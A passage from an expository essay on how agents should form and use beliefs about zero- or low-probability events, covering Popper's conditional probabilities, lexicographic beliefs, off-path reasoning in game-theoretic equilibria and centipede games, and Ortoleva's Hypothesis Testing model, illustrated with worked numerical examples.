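- If G is part of F and F is part of E, then P(G given E) = P(G given F) × P(F given E).

When P(F given E) is positive, the second condition is Bayes' rule. When P(F given E) is zero, both sides of the condition are zero whatever the value of P(G given F), so the agent can have a definite belief about G given F without dividing by zero.

Popper's system applies to sentences and presupposes no logic. Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, gives its six axioms, which in simpler notation are:

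1. P does not have the same value for every pair of sentences.
2. If a and b are equally probable given every sentence, then every sentence is as probable given a as given b.
3. P(a given a) = P(b given b).
4. P(a and b given c) ≤ P(a given c).
5. P(a and b given c) = P(a given b and c) × P(b given c).
6. P(a given b) + P(not-a given b) = P(b given b), unless every sentence has the same probability given b as b itself has.

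Popper derives the usual laws of probability from these axioms. The exception in the sixth axiom covers contradictions and may cover other sentences. Given any such sentence, every sentence has probability one, including the negation of the given sentence.

The best argument for this approach is that people already have the beliefs it describes. Hájek thinks it self-evident that the probability of anything possible given itself is one, but the ratio formula leaves this probability undefined when the condition has probability zero.

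But the axioms hardly restrict what those beliefs are. Pruss (2015), in *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities*, points out that there is no logical connection between an agent's unconditional probabilities and her probabilities given null events. We could combine one person's beliefs about everything she considers possible with another person's beliefs about everything the first considers null, and still satisfy the axioms. The product rule doesn't link the two sets of beliefs, because every part of a null event is itself null. For example, a woman who has sensible beliefs about arms and gives probability zero to having a tentacle could believe that, if she had one, the safest thing would be to cut it off.

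The axioms also do not help someone who has to retract something she learned. Suppose she conditions on "I have a tentacle" and later finds that it was a rubber sleeve. If she then also conditions on "I do not have a tentacle", she has conditioned on a contradiction, and Easwaran notes that all her probabilities become one. She would have done better to condition on "I seem to have a tentacle".

### Ranked beliefs and a worked choice

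Dominiak and colleagues prove that the two conditions above are equivalent to following a simple procedure. The agent keeps a ranked list of probability distributions. When she observes an event, she applies Bayes' rule to the first distribution on the list that gives the event a positive probability. John Kemeny proved a similar result in 1955 for Popper's axioms in languages with finitely many basic sentences.

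Suppose the woman's first-rank belief gives probability one to waking up with an ordinary arm. Her second-rank belief covers mornings with a tentacle and gives 90% to a hallucination and 10% to secret surgery. She wakes up with a tentacle and can either call an ambulance or drive herself to hospital. The costs are invented:

| Act | Cost if she is hallucinating | Cost if it was surgery | Expected cost |
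|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | $500 | $2,500 | $700 |
| Drive herself | $50,000 | $0 | $45,000 |

Her first-rank belief excludes what she sees, so she acts on her second-rank belief and calls an ambulance. The exact figures hardly matter, because driving would be better only if the chance of a hallucination were below about 5%. If the hospital then ruled out both hallucination and surgery, she would need a third-rank belief.

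The agent uses her highest-ranked belief that doesn't rule out the event, however improbable that belief made it. Dominiak and colleagues imagine a coin that might land on either of two edges, one of them worn, or on one of two marked spots. The agent's second-rank belief gives the worn edge one chance in eight and the other edge the rest, and only her third-rank belief allows for the marked spots. If she hears that the coin landed either on the worn edge or on a marked spot, she becomes certain that it was the worn edge, and she would be just as certain if her second-rank belief had given that edge one chance in a billion. The Hypothesis Testing model, a more general theory, avoids this because its choice of belief also depends on how probable each distribution made the event.

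In the account so far, the second-rank belief has no influence until the tentacle appears. Blume and colleagues let it influence the agent's choice of plan the night before. Their agent compares two plans by expected utility under her first-rank belief. If they tie, she compares them under her second-rank belief, and so on down the list. This rule is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

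| Plan | First-rank expected cost | Second-rank expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance if there is a tentacle | $0 | $700 |
| Drive if there is a tentacle | $0 | $45,000 |
| Pay one cent tonight for insurance that covers every cost | $0.01 | $0.01 |

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer looks only at the first column of costs, so she is indifferent between calling and driving. An agent who uses her ranked beliefs only after a surprise is also indifferent, although she will call in the morning. The lexicographic agent breaks the tie in favour of calling. Blume and colleagues show that lexicographic agents satisfy admissibility and have usable beliefs given any event, provided that no state is null in Savage's sense.

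The insurance shows the weakness of the rule. The lexicographic agent won't pay the cent, even if driving would cost a trillion dollars, because nothing in the second column can make up for a loss in the first. She prefers calling to driving, but she would plan to drive if choosing to call carried a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a cent on an ordinary morning. Standard theory excludes such preferences with the Archimedean axiom, under which a strict preference survives a small enough chance of something worse. Blume and colleagues had to weaken this axiom to allow them.

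They also prove that, when the number of states is finite, a single distribution with infinitesimal probabilities can produce the same preferences as ranked beliefs. If the tentacle has infinitesimal probability ε, the two plans without insurance have expected costs of $700ε and $45,000ε, both less than a cent, so an agent with these probabilities also turns down the insurance.

A lexicographic agent's lower-ranked beliefs are not always beliefs about what happens if the higher-ranked ones fail. Blume and colleagues describe a coin whose first-rank distribution is half heads and half tails, and whose second-rank distribution is half heads and half edge. Heads could appear in both because the second distribution concerns a dishonest toss, which the agent considers only when an honest one is ruled out, but her preferences don't reveal any such belief if no bet can distinguish honest heads from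 dishonest heads. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, accepts this interpretation of lower-ranked beliefs for lists whose levels don't overlap, but finds it much less appealing when the model contains redundant states.

### When the answer depends on the description

Continuous quantities cause a further difficulty, the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. Suppose a point lies somewhere on a globe, with every equal area equally likely to contain it. The regions within 30 degrees of the poles cover about 13% of the surface. Someone then learns that the point is on a particular great circle through both poles. A third of that circle lies in the polar regions, so the probability that the point is in those regions should, it seems, rise to a third.

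Easwaran explains why a third can't be the right probability if she learned her line of longitude by measuring it. Any result would raise her probability from 13% to 33%, and she would have known this before measuring. To avoid this, she has to stay at 13% whatever the measurement shows. A slightly imprecise measurement would place her in a thin wedge between two neighbouring lines of longitude. The wedge narrows towards the poles, so only a small part of its area is polar.

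But a second observer could redraw the map so that the same circle becomes the equator, and learn that the point is on it by measuring latitude. A thin band around an equator has the same width all the way round, so a third of its area lies in the regions that were polar on the old map. Both observers have learned that the point is on the same circle, but the correct probability that it lies in those regions is 13% for the first observer and 33% for the second.

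The disagreement could affect a practical decision. Suppose two gauges have independent errors, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, and an engineer learns that the errors are exactly equal. If she learns this from a display of their difference, which reads zero, the probability that the shared error is less than half a degree is 52%. If she learns it from a display of their ratio, which reads one, the probability is 22%.

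Easwaran recommends treating a conditional probability as dependent on both the event observed and the set of possible results it came from. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld object that a statistician who hears only that the event occurred must still be able to say how probable other things are. Easwaran replies that in scientific practice the experiment supplies the set of possible results. Popper's functions do not take this set as an input. An agent who uses them in infinite cases may therefore have to accept that every possible result of some experiment would raise her confidence in the same conclusion.

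This problem arises for an agent who prepares beliefs about exact readings on a continuous scale. Her instruction for what to believe "if the errors are equal" is incomplete until she specifies how she would learn that they are equal. The woman with two hypotheses about her tentacle avoids the problem because her ranked list gives a single answer for every event.

### Whether rationality requires back-up beliefs

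Philosophers often defend the laws of probability by showing that an agent who breaks them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. A bet on a conditional probability is called off unless the condition holds. If the agent gives the condition probability zero, she is certain that the bet will be called off. She can then offer any odds without expecting to lose anything, so this argument gives her no reason to have sensible beliefs conditional on that event, or to have any at all.

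Admissibility does give her a reason. Suppose she sells two bets for 20 cents each. One pays a dollar if a tentacle appears and she is hallucinating, and the other pays a dollar if a tentacle appears and she isn't. If no tentacle appears, she refunds both buyers. If one does, she has taken 40 cents and owes a dollar. She can lose from these sales and can't gain from them, so making both is inadmissible. But admissibility doesn't determine what her back-up belief should be, because she could avoid the loss just as well by being certain that she would not be hallucinating.

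Hájek and Easwaran disagree about whether an agent needs any beliefs about possibilities she has already ruled out. Hájek holds that someone who knows a die landed odd should still give probability one to its having landed even, given that it landed even. Easwaran finds no clear meaning in this. He compares it to "if Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, then someone else did", which makes sense to us only because we admit that we could be wrong about Oswald. He says that an agent who learns she was mistaken must first withdraw the mistaken belief and then condition from her revised position.

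Whether an agent needs beliefs in advance about what would follow from an event of probability zero seems to depend on why the probability is zero. An agent waiting for the dart to land is certain that it will hit some point to which she gives probability zero, so she needs beliefs about what follows from each landing point. An agent who gives the tentacle probability zero doesn't expect to need any such belief. If it appears, she will need one, but she can form it then, provided she has time to think. If she has to write instructions in advance for somebody who can't think at the time, she should choose a response beforehand, which takes almost no effort if she has already thought of the event.

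### Treating small probabilities as zero

Some philosophers defend ignoring certain possibilities whose probabilities are above zero. Nicholas Smith argues that practical decisions never demand unlimited precision, so every decision has some probability below which a rational agent may ignore an outcome. Bradley Monton also defends ignoring very small probabilities. He points out that a person lives only once, so she can't count on unlikely gains and losses averaging out over many lives. Their proposals would deal with Pascal's Mugging directly, since the agent could keep her five dollars no matter how many lives the stranger promised to save.

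Critics, including Petra Kosonen, reply that it is hard to say which outcomes such an agent should ignore. With a threshold of one in a million, she would ignore every particular sequence of twenty coin flips. On one version of the proposal, she conditions on none of the ignored outcomes occurring, so if she ignores every possible sequence, she is dividing by zero again. She could avoid this by describing outcomes more broadly, for instance by the number of heads, but then her choices depend on how she groups outcomes. If a factory can fail in 50,000 ways, each with a chance of one in ten million, she ignores all of them when she considers them separately, although the chance of some failure is about 0.5%.

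Rounding down also brings back the admissibility problem, since an agent who treats the tentacle's probability as zero has no reason to accept free insurance against it. She could use the ignored outcomes to break ties, as the lexicographic agent does, but she still wouldn't pay a cent for the insurance.

If she rounds small probabilities down to zero only when she plans, she is better off in one respect than an agent with a true null event, because her beliefs keep the small probabilities. She can make no plans for the tentacle and still, when it appears, condition on it as usual and conclude that she is probably hallucinating. She could not do this if she had deleted the unlikely hypotheses from her beliefs to save effort.

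Even with her beliefs intact, she has to work out a response while something alarming is happening, and perhaps while hallucinating. She can make this easier by planning for a broader event. The chance that she will one day wake up with a medical emergency she never specifically considered is far above any reasonable threshold, so she has good reason to keep a phone by the bed and decide in advance not to drive if that happens.

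## Plans for moves that should never occur in a game

The woman's plans for what to do about a tentacle could not affect whether she woke up with one. But in a game, which for economists is any situation where each person's outcome also depends on what others choose, a plan for an event can be the reason the event never happens. Game theorists therefore define a player's strategy as a complete policy that gives a move for every point at which she might have to choose, including points she expects never to reach.

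### A threat that nobody tests

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the new firm enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market or fight it with a price war.

| What happens | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | −1 |

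In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this game, the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates. In another, the incumbent plans to fight, so the entrant stays out. If the incumbent would fight with probability q, entering is worth 1 − 2q to the entrant, so it stays out whenever it thinks a fight is more likely than not. An observer would never see a price war, even though the incumbent's plan to start one keeps the entrant out.

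Expected utility theory doesn't rule out the plan to fight, because an incumbent that is certain the entrant will stay out expects to get 2 whichever response it plans. The woman who gave the tentacle probability zero was in the same position when she compared calling an ambulance with using the kitchen knife. But if the entrant did come in, fighting would leave the incumbent with 2 less than accommodating would.

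The economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such threats in 1965 by extending the test to every subgame. A subgame is everything that can follow from a point at which the player to move knows exactly what has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the strategies are also in equilibrium within each subgame, including those that play never reaches. Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so the plan to fight fails the test. When players can see all earlier moves, they can find a subgame-perfect equilibrium by backward induction, working out the last decisions first and moving back towards the start. Here the incumbent would accommodate, so the entrant enters.

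*Backward Induction* (2017) describes a Cold War game with the same structure. In one equilibrium, the Soviet Union leaves Western Europe alone because it expects an American nuclear strike if it attacks. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because a nuclear war would be too destructive for the Americans as well. In the remaining equilibrium, the Soviets attack and the Americans mount only a conventional defence, which fails.

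A player in this position has good reason to make the threat credible. Suppose that before the entrant decides, the incumbent signs a public contract to pay 3 to a third party if it accommodates. Accommodating would now leave it with −2, so it would fight. The entrant sees this and stays out, and the incumbent gets 2 instead of 1 without paying the penalty.

The contract is still worth signing if fewer than a third of entrants ignore it. If a fraction p of them come in anyway, the incumbent averages 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, compared with 1 without a contract. But each time an entrant comes in, the incumbent has to start a price war that it would rather avoid. Subgame perfection requires every response to be optimal when it is made, so the incumbent can benefit from a disposition to fight only if some earlier move, such as signing the contract, makes fighting the better response. The incumbent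 would not need a contract if its rival could read its policy directly.

### Unexpected moves as mistakes

Selten later found that subgame perfection does not rule out every empty threat. Suppose the entrant can build either a large plant or a small one, with the same payoffs as before, and the incumbent sees that the entrant has entered but not which plant it has built. The incumbent then never knows exactly what has happened, so the only subgame is the whole game. Subgame perfection therefore no longer rules out the plan to fight, although fighting is the worse response to either plant. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten admits that he used the word "perfect" too early, renames the old concept "subgame perfect", and gives "perfect" a new definition.

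The new definition, trembling-hand perfection, starts from a version of the game in which players make mistakes, as if their hands might tremble, so every available move has at least some small positive probability. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the probability of mistakes approaches zero. If the entrant comes in by mistake with probability ε, a plan to fight is worth 2 − 3ε to the incumbent and a plan to accommodate is worth 2 − ε. Accommodating is better by 2ε, which is always positive, so the definition rules out the plan to fight. An agent with lexicographic probabilities also breaks the tie between the two plans in favor of accommodating.

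In *Sequential Equilibria* (1982), Kreps and Wilson added explicit beliefs. At every information set, which is a set of positions that a player can't tell apart, she must have beliefs about how the game has gone, even if the expected moves never lead there. A sequential equilibrium must satisfy two conditions. Sequential rationality requires every decision to belong to an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs. Consistency restricts the beliefs themselves.

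Along the expected path, consistent beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Off that path, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so Kreps and Wilson use a limit. They take a sequence of strategies that give every move a positive probability and approach the equilibrium strategies. Bayes' rule gives beliefs at every point in the sequence, and a consistent belief is the limit of these.

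In the example of the two plants, suppose the entrant builds a small plant by mistake with probability ε and a large one with probability 3ε. After an unexpected entry, the incumbent should think there is a 25% chance that the plant is small, however tiny ε is. If the probability of a large plant is ε² instead, the incumbent becomes certain that the plant is small as ε approaches zero. Other ratios can produce any other belief, so consistency doesn't restrict what the incumbent may believe about the plant. It does restrict beliefs about anything the entrant didn't know. If demand is strong with probability 70% and the entrant couldn't tell whether it was, the chance of a mistaken entry can't depend on demand, so the incumbent must still think there is a 70% chance that demand is strong.

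Perfect and sequential equilibria are usually the same. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen combine their own proof with an earlier result to show this for generic games, roughly those without special coincidences among the payoffs.

Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, show that consistent beliefs need not fit any single conjecture about the opponents' strategies, although Kreps and Wilson had claimed that they always would. Suppose two guards should both stay at their posts, and their captain learns from an alarm that at least one has left. If each guard independently leaves by mistake with probability ε, the chance that both have left is only ε². As ε approaches zero, the captain's belief approaches certainty that exactly one guard has left, with each equally likely to be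 the one. No single conjecture about the guards' independent strategies produces this belief. If both guards sometimes leave, the captain must give some probability to both having left, and if only one ever leaves, the captain knows which.

Kreps and Ramey also see a conflict between the spirit of that requirement and sequential rationality. If the captain concludes that a guard is following some other strategy, it seems she should use that strategy to predict what he does next. But in a sequential equilibrium, she still predicts everyone's later moves from the original strategies. This makes sense if departures are isolated slips. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that this explanation is logically consistent but questions whether it is empirically plausible.

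### Unexpected moves as deliberate choices

Under forward induction, a player assumes that an unexpected move had a purpose and revises her beliefs to fit it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2001), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, credit Elon Kohlberg with the earliest example they know of. They add that strategic stability, a test by Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens that uses only the table of strategies and payoffs, typically selects outcomes that fit this reasoning.

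In one of their examples, to which I have added a setting, Ann can stay at home, in which case she and Bob get 2 each. If she goes out, Bob learns this, and each then chooses between the theatre and a football match without knowing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in the table.

| | Bob goes to the theatre | Bob goes to the match |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to the theatre | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
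| Ann goes to the match | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, Ann stays at home, and she and Bob would both choose the match if she went out. Suppose she does go out. If Bob thinks this was a slip, he still expects her to follow the rest of her plan, so he goes to the match. If he thinks she meant it, he should reason that she gave up a certain payoff of 2, while the match could give her at most 1. She must be going to the theatre in the hope of getting 3, so he should go there too. If Ann expects him to reason like this, she won't stay at home.

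Bob should choose the theatre if he is more than 75% confident that Ann is going there. Suppose he initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that she would go out by mistake and then go to the match, and a 1 in 100 chance that she would go out deliberately to go to the theatre. Once she has gone out, he should be about 91% confident that she meant to, and choose the theatre. If he had initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, he should choose the match. Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects his choice, as with the explanations of the tentacle.

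But if Bob gave probability zero to Ann's going out, he can't use the ratio, because its denominator is zero. Battigalli and Siniscalchi's concept of strong belief covers this case. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at the start and remains certain for as long as her observations don't rule it out. A rational Ann might go out if she expected to meet Bob at the theatre, so if Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he still believes it after she goes out. He then expects her at the theatre.

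It matters which belief he holds in this way. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose the match. Her going out is compatible with either belief but not with both, so he has to give up at least one. If he thinks she slipped, he gives up the first, at least for that move, whereas under forward induction he gives up the second. Logic and Bayes' rule permit either revision. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that the stay-at-home equilibrium is compatible with both players being rational, being certain at the start that the other is rational, being certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They don't claim that any one version of forward induction is right. The economist Pietro Ortoleva has applied another rule, the Hypothesis Testing model, to equilibria in games.

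Forward induction also works only if Bob's model includes the right hypothesis about Ann. If no version of Ann in his model expects him at the theatre, no rational version would go out. When she does, he has to conclude that she is irrational, and he may as well go to the match. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this with a model that contains every coherent system of beliefs the players could have about each other. A real Bob may not have thought of the relevant one, just as the woman may not have thought of the true cause of her tentacle.

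### The backward-induction puzzle

In the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal published in 1981, two players take turns to stop the game or continue. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, uses payoffs that give this version when each player has two moves:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
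| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4, Bob prefers 6 to 5, so he would stop. At move 3, Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she would stop too. Bob would then stop at move 2, so Ann stops at move 1. They end up with 2 and 1, although both would do better if the game lasted until move 3.

Suppose, however, that Ann continues at move 1. According to backward induction, Bob should stop because she would stop at move 3. But she has just departed from backward induction herself. If Bob thinks there is a chance p that she will continue again, continuing gives him 3(1 − p) + 6p = 3 + 3p. When p is above a third, this is more than the 4 he gets by stopping. Continuing at move 1 and planning to stop at move 3 is therefore rational for Ann if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that her first move will make Bob doubt she will stop, and so lead him to continue.

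Aumann's defence relies on common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), he proved that if the players have common knowledge of their rationality, and each can see all earlier moves, the game ends as backward induction predicts. The proof assumes what Aumann calls substantive rationality, which means that each player would act rationally at every point where it could be her turn, even points she knows play will not reach.

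Critics answered that the argument for stopping is self-defeating, because it depends on what would happen if Ann continued, and if she continued, the players would no longer have common knowledge of rationality. Aumann considers this objection unsound, but he also found a proof for the centipede game that avoids it by requiring players to be rational only at the points they actually reach.

Suppose that under common knowledge of rationality, play could get as far as move 3 but no further. Then in some case Bob would continue at move 2, knowing that Ann was about to stop. He would get 3 when he could have had 4 by stopping, which a rational player would not accept. So move 3 can't be the last move that play reaches. A similar argument rules out moves 2 and 4, which leaves only move 1.

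This proof is valid, but it doesn't specify what Bob should do if Ann continues anyway. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argues that this gap also undermines the conclusion about Ann. A rational player stays on the expected path because of what she thinks would happen if she left it, so he argues that a theory that doesn't cover that case can't establish that staying is rational. A player who left the path would give the others evidence of irrationality that they would be foolish to ignore.

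Binmore prefers a different equilibrium, which he describes for a three-move centipede. The first player still stops at once, but the second would continue with probability one third if he got to move. In the four-move game, the same probability would make Ann indifferent between stopping and continuing at move 1. She stops, but continuing would have been just as rational, so Bob could not treat it as proof that she is irrational. Binmore later accepts, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

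The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objects that players may change their minds about each other after a surprise. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), he constructed a model in which the players have common knowledge of rationality but the game does not end as backward induction predicts. A three-move game shows how this can happen. Each player gets 2 if Ann stops at once, 1 if Bob stops next, nothing if Ann stops at her second turn, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at once and would take her continuing as a sign that she chooses badly. If he would then think it more than two-thirds likely that she would stop at her second turn, he should stop before she can. Ann, who knows how he would react, should therefore stop at once. Both act rationally on their beliefs,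 and they get 2 each instead of 3.

Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, shows that Aumann and Stalnaker are both right under their own definitions. They differ over how to read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". On Aumann's reading, Bob imagines reaching his turn while keeping his actual beliefs about what Ann would do later. On Stalnaker's reading, Bob considers the situation he would be in if Ann had really continued, where his beliefs about her may be different. Stalnaker's reading seems better for someone who has to act after a surprise, since Bob can't ignore how he reached his turn.

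Bob could instead keep believing that Ann is rational but revise his view of how far she has reasoned about him. Battigalli and Siniscalchi examine the principle that a player should assume her opponent is as strategically sophisticated as the opponent's moves allow. In a centipede game with the same ranking of outcomes as Aumann's, this principle supports backward induction. When Ann continues, Bob concludes that she is rational and expects him to be rational, but has not followed the argument all the way back. He still expects her to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2.

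The same principle contradicts backward induction in a game that they take from the economist Philip Reny:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 0 |

By backward induction, each player would stop at every turn, so if Ann continues at move 1, Bob should still expect her to stop at move 3. But a plan to stop at move 3 would give her at most 2, and she could have had 3 by stopping at move 1. A rational Ann could have continued only in the hope of getting 4, which requires Bob to choose foolishly at move 4. If Bob still believes that she is rational, he should expect her to continue at move 3. He should then continue at move 2, stop at move 4 and collect 3. Both lines of reasoning predict that Ann will stop at move 1, so if she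 does, an observer can't tell which one Bob uses.

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, raised a related objection about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of a fixed number of rounds. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff within a round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Backward induction from the last round implies that they should always defect. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) reports Pettit and Sugden's complaint that this argument assumes, without justification, that the players believe they will be rational in later rounds. The paper replies that the argument only needs the players not to believe they will be irrational later. This weaker assumption is easy to grant before play begins, but after a few surprising moves a player may well believe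 that later play will be irrational.

How soon that happens depends on what else could explain the moves. Suppose Bob thinks a rational Ann would continue by mistake one time in 1,000, and that there is one chance in a million that Ann is someone who always continues. After she has continued once, a mistake is still about a thousand times more probable. After she has continued twice, the two explanations are equally probable, and after three times she is about a thousand times more likely to be someone who always continues. In a longer centipede with the same pattern of payoffs, Bob should start continuing after Ann has done so twice. A rational Ann who foresees this may have a reason to imitate someone who always continues.

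Accurate predictors also have to reason about situations that may never arise. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a discussion of FDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a predictor who is deciding whether to send someone a letter demanding money. He has to work out whether she would pay if she read it, although her answer may mean that he never sends it in those circumstances. The philosopher Ben Levinstein compares this to backward induction, which also starts from a final decision that the players would face only if they had not been rational. In the entry game, however, someone using backward induction takes the entry as given and works out what the incumbent should do next. Under FDT, the person reading the letter also considers how her answer affects whether she receives it. The incumbent could get that advantage only by signing a contract.

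## Replacing the model after a surprise

Yudkowsky said that if he saw a hole in the sky, he would conclude that he had been wrong to assign such a tiny prior. Bayes' rule has no step for reaching that conclusion, because an agent who conditions on a surprise only works out what her prior implies and never questions the prior itself. Questioning it seems reasonable, though, if she took it from a model she chose because it was simple and usually worked.

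Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, turns this reaction into a rule. He describes an investor whose economic model makes a financial crisis possible but very unlikely. When a crisis comes, she could condition on it and keep the same model, or she could decide that the model was wrong and look for another. Ortoleva wants a theory that covers events of probability zero and also fits how people react to low-probability events. He cites evidence that people overreact to dramatic news, even when they are experts and have an incentive to be accurate.

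### The Hypothesis Testing model

The agent has several candidate priors and a "prior over priors", ρ, which gives each candidate a weight according to how plausible she finds it. She also has a threshold ε, which can be zero or any number below one. She then follows these steps:

1. Before observing anything, she adopts the candidate with the greatest weight and ignores the rest.
2. When she observes an event A, she checks what probability her adopted prior π gave it.
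3. If π(A) is above ε, she keeps π and conditions it on A.
4. If π(A) is ε or less, she goes back to ρ and updates it by Bayes' rule, which makes each candidate's new weight proportional to ρ(π) × π(A). She adopts the candidate that now has the greatest weight and conditions it on A.

Suppose the investor has two models of the stock market. The chance of a crash each year is 1% in the calm model and 20% in the fragile model, and years are independent in both. She gives the calm model a weight of 90% and the fragile model 10%, and sets her threshold at 2%. Then the market crashes. The crash had a probability of 1% under the calm model, which is below her threshold, so she goes back to ρ. The calm model scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the fragile model scores 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so she adopts the fragile model.

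A Bayesian with the same weights would average the two models' forecasts throughout.

| Chance of a crash | Hypothesis Testing | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|
| In year one | 1% | 2.9% |
| In year two, after a quiet year | 1% | 2.6% |
| In year two, after a crash | 20% | 14.1% |

After the crash, the Bayesian is 69% confident in the fragile model, but she still gives the calm model some weight, which lowers her estimate of the chance of another crash. Suppose a crash would cost either investor $100,000 and a year's insurance costs $2,000. In year one, the Bayesian buys it and the investor who follows the Hypothesis Testing rule doesn't. If the price rises to $17,000 after the crash, only the second investor, who has switched models, will pay it. The Hypothesis Testing rule therefore leaves an investor less prepared before the crash than averaging the models would, and more alarmed after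 it.

Her forecast also depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5% instead of 2%, she would keep the calm model and still put the chance of another crash at 1%. But a model that fails the test isn't always replaced. If she had given the calm model a weight of 99%, it would have scored 0.0099 against the fragile model's 0.002, and she would have adopted the calm model again.

Ortoleva gives several reasons why someone might use only one model at a time. Some are purely psychological, such as a dislike of being reminded how little one knows. Two others could also justify the practice. Estimating a model takes work, so an agent may do better to examine alternatives only when she has reason to. An agent who considers very complex theories may also overfit her data, mistaking accidental patterns for real ones and so predicting worse. Neither reason matters much to an investor with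 two simple models, but both could matter to one with thousands.

### Coherence in place of consistency

In Ortoleva's framework, dynamic consistency means that learning A shouldn't change how the agent ranks two acts that differ only if A is true. Together with his other axioms, this implies Bayes' rule for every event with positive probability. The investor violates dynamic consistency. Before year one, she can agree to buy insurance for year two at $10,000, with the deal cancelled unless the market crashes in year one. She declines, because under the calm model the insurance would be worth only $1,000 even after a crash. After the crash, she would buy it, because she now values it at $20,000.

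Ortoleva replaces this requirement with an axiom called Dynamic Coherence, which forbids a kind of circular belief. Suppose the woman with the tentacle reacts to information as follows:

- If she learns that the cause was a hallucination or surgery, she becomes certain that it was surgery.
- If she learns that it was surgery or an unknown agent, she becomes certain that it was the agent.
- If she learns that it was the agent or a hallucination, she becomes certain that it was a hallucination.

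After learning any one of these facts, she is certain of the next one in the list, and after learning the last, she is certain of the first. When events form such a circle, of any length, Dynamic Coherence requires her to have the same preferences after learning the first event as after learning the last. She violates this axiom because her beliefs differ between the two cases and would lead her to choose differently.

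Ortoleva proves that an agent satisfies Dynamic Coherence and his other axioms exactly when her choices fit the Hypothesis Testing model. If she is also dynamically consistent, the model can represent her choices with a threshold of zero, so she uses Bayes' rule whenever it applies and goes back to ρ only after a null event.

The axiom is weaker than it may seem. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, considers an agent who never gives probability zero to anything compatible with what she has learned. She can be certain of one event after learning another only if the first follows logically from the second. If she would be certain of each event in a circle after learning the one before, the events must therefore all be the same. Dynamic Coherence then requires only that she have the same preferences after the same information. However she revised her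 beliefs, some choice of ρ, with a threshold close to one, would describe her.

So the axiom gives little guidance about what to believe after an unlikely event. That depends mostly on the candidate priors and their weights, and an agent with unreasonable candidates can still satisfy every axiom.

### Ranked beliefs and unexpected moves

With a threshold of zero, the Hypothesis Testing agent resembles an agent with a ranked list of back-up beliefs. Dominiak and colleagues, who call such a list "ordered surprises", prove that the Hypothesis Testing model can reproduce any such list if the weights in ρ fall steeply enough from one belief to the next. In their coin example, the second-ranked belief gives the worn edge one chance in eight, and only the third allows for the marked spots. If the second belief has more than eight times the weight of the third, the agent will adopt the second whenever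 the worn edge is still possible.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a Hypothesis Testing agent's weights may fall more gradually. Dominiak and colleagues give the three beliefs weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent learns that the coin landed on one of the two edges or one of the marked spots, the second belief scores 1/3 and the third scores 1/6, so she adopts the second and gives the worn edge a probability of 1/8. If she learns instead that the coin landed on the worn edge or a marked spot, the second belief scores 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, which is lower than the third belief's score, so she adopts the third and gives the worn edge a probability of zero.

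The only difference is that the better-informed agent has also ruled out the other edge, which ought to make the worn edge more likely. No conditional probability system allows this. The problem comes from selecting a single belief, since an agent who averaged the two surviving beliefs would raise the probability of the worn edge from 8% to 20%. An agent with a fixed ranking makes the opposite error and becomes certain of the worn edge.

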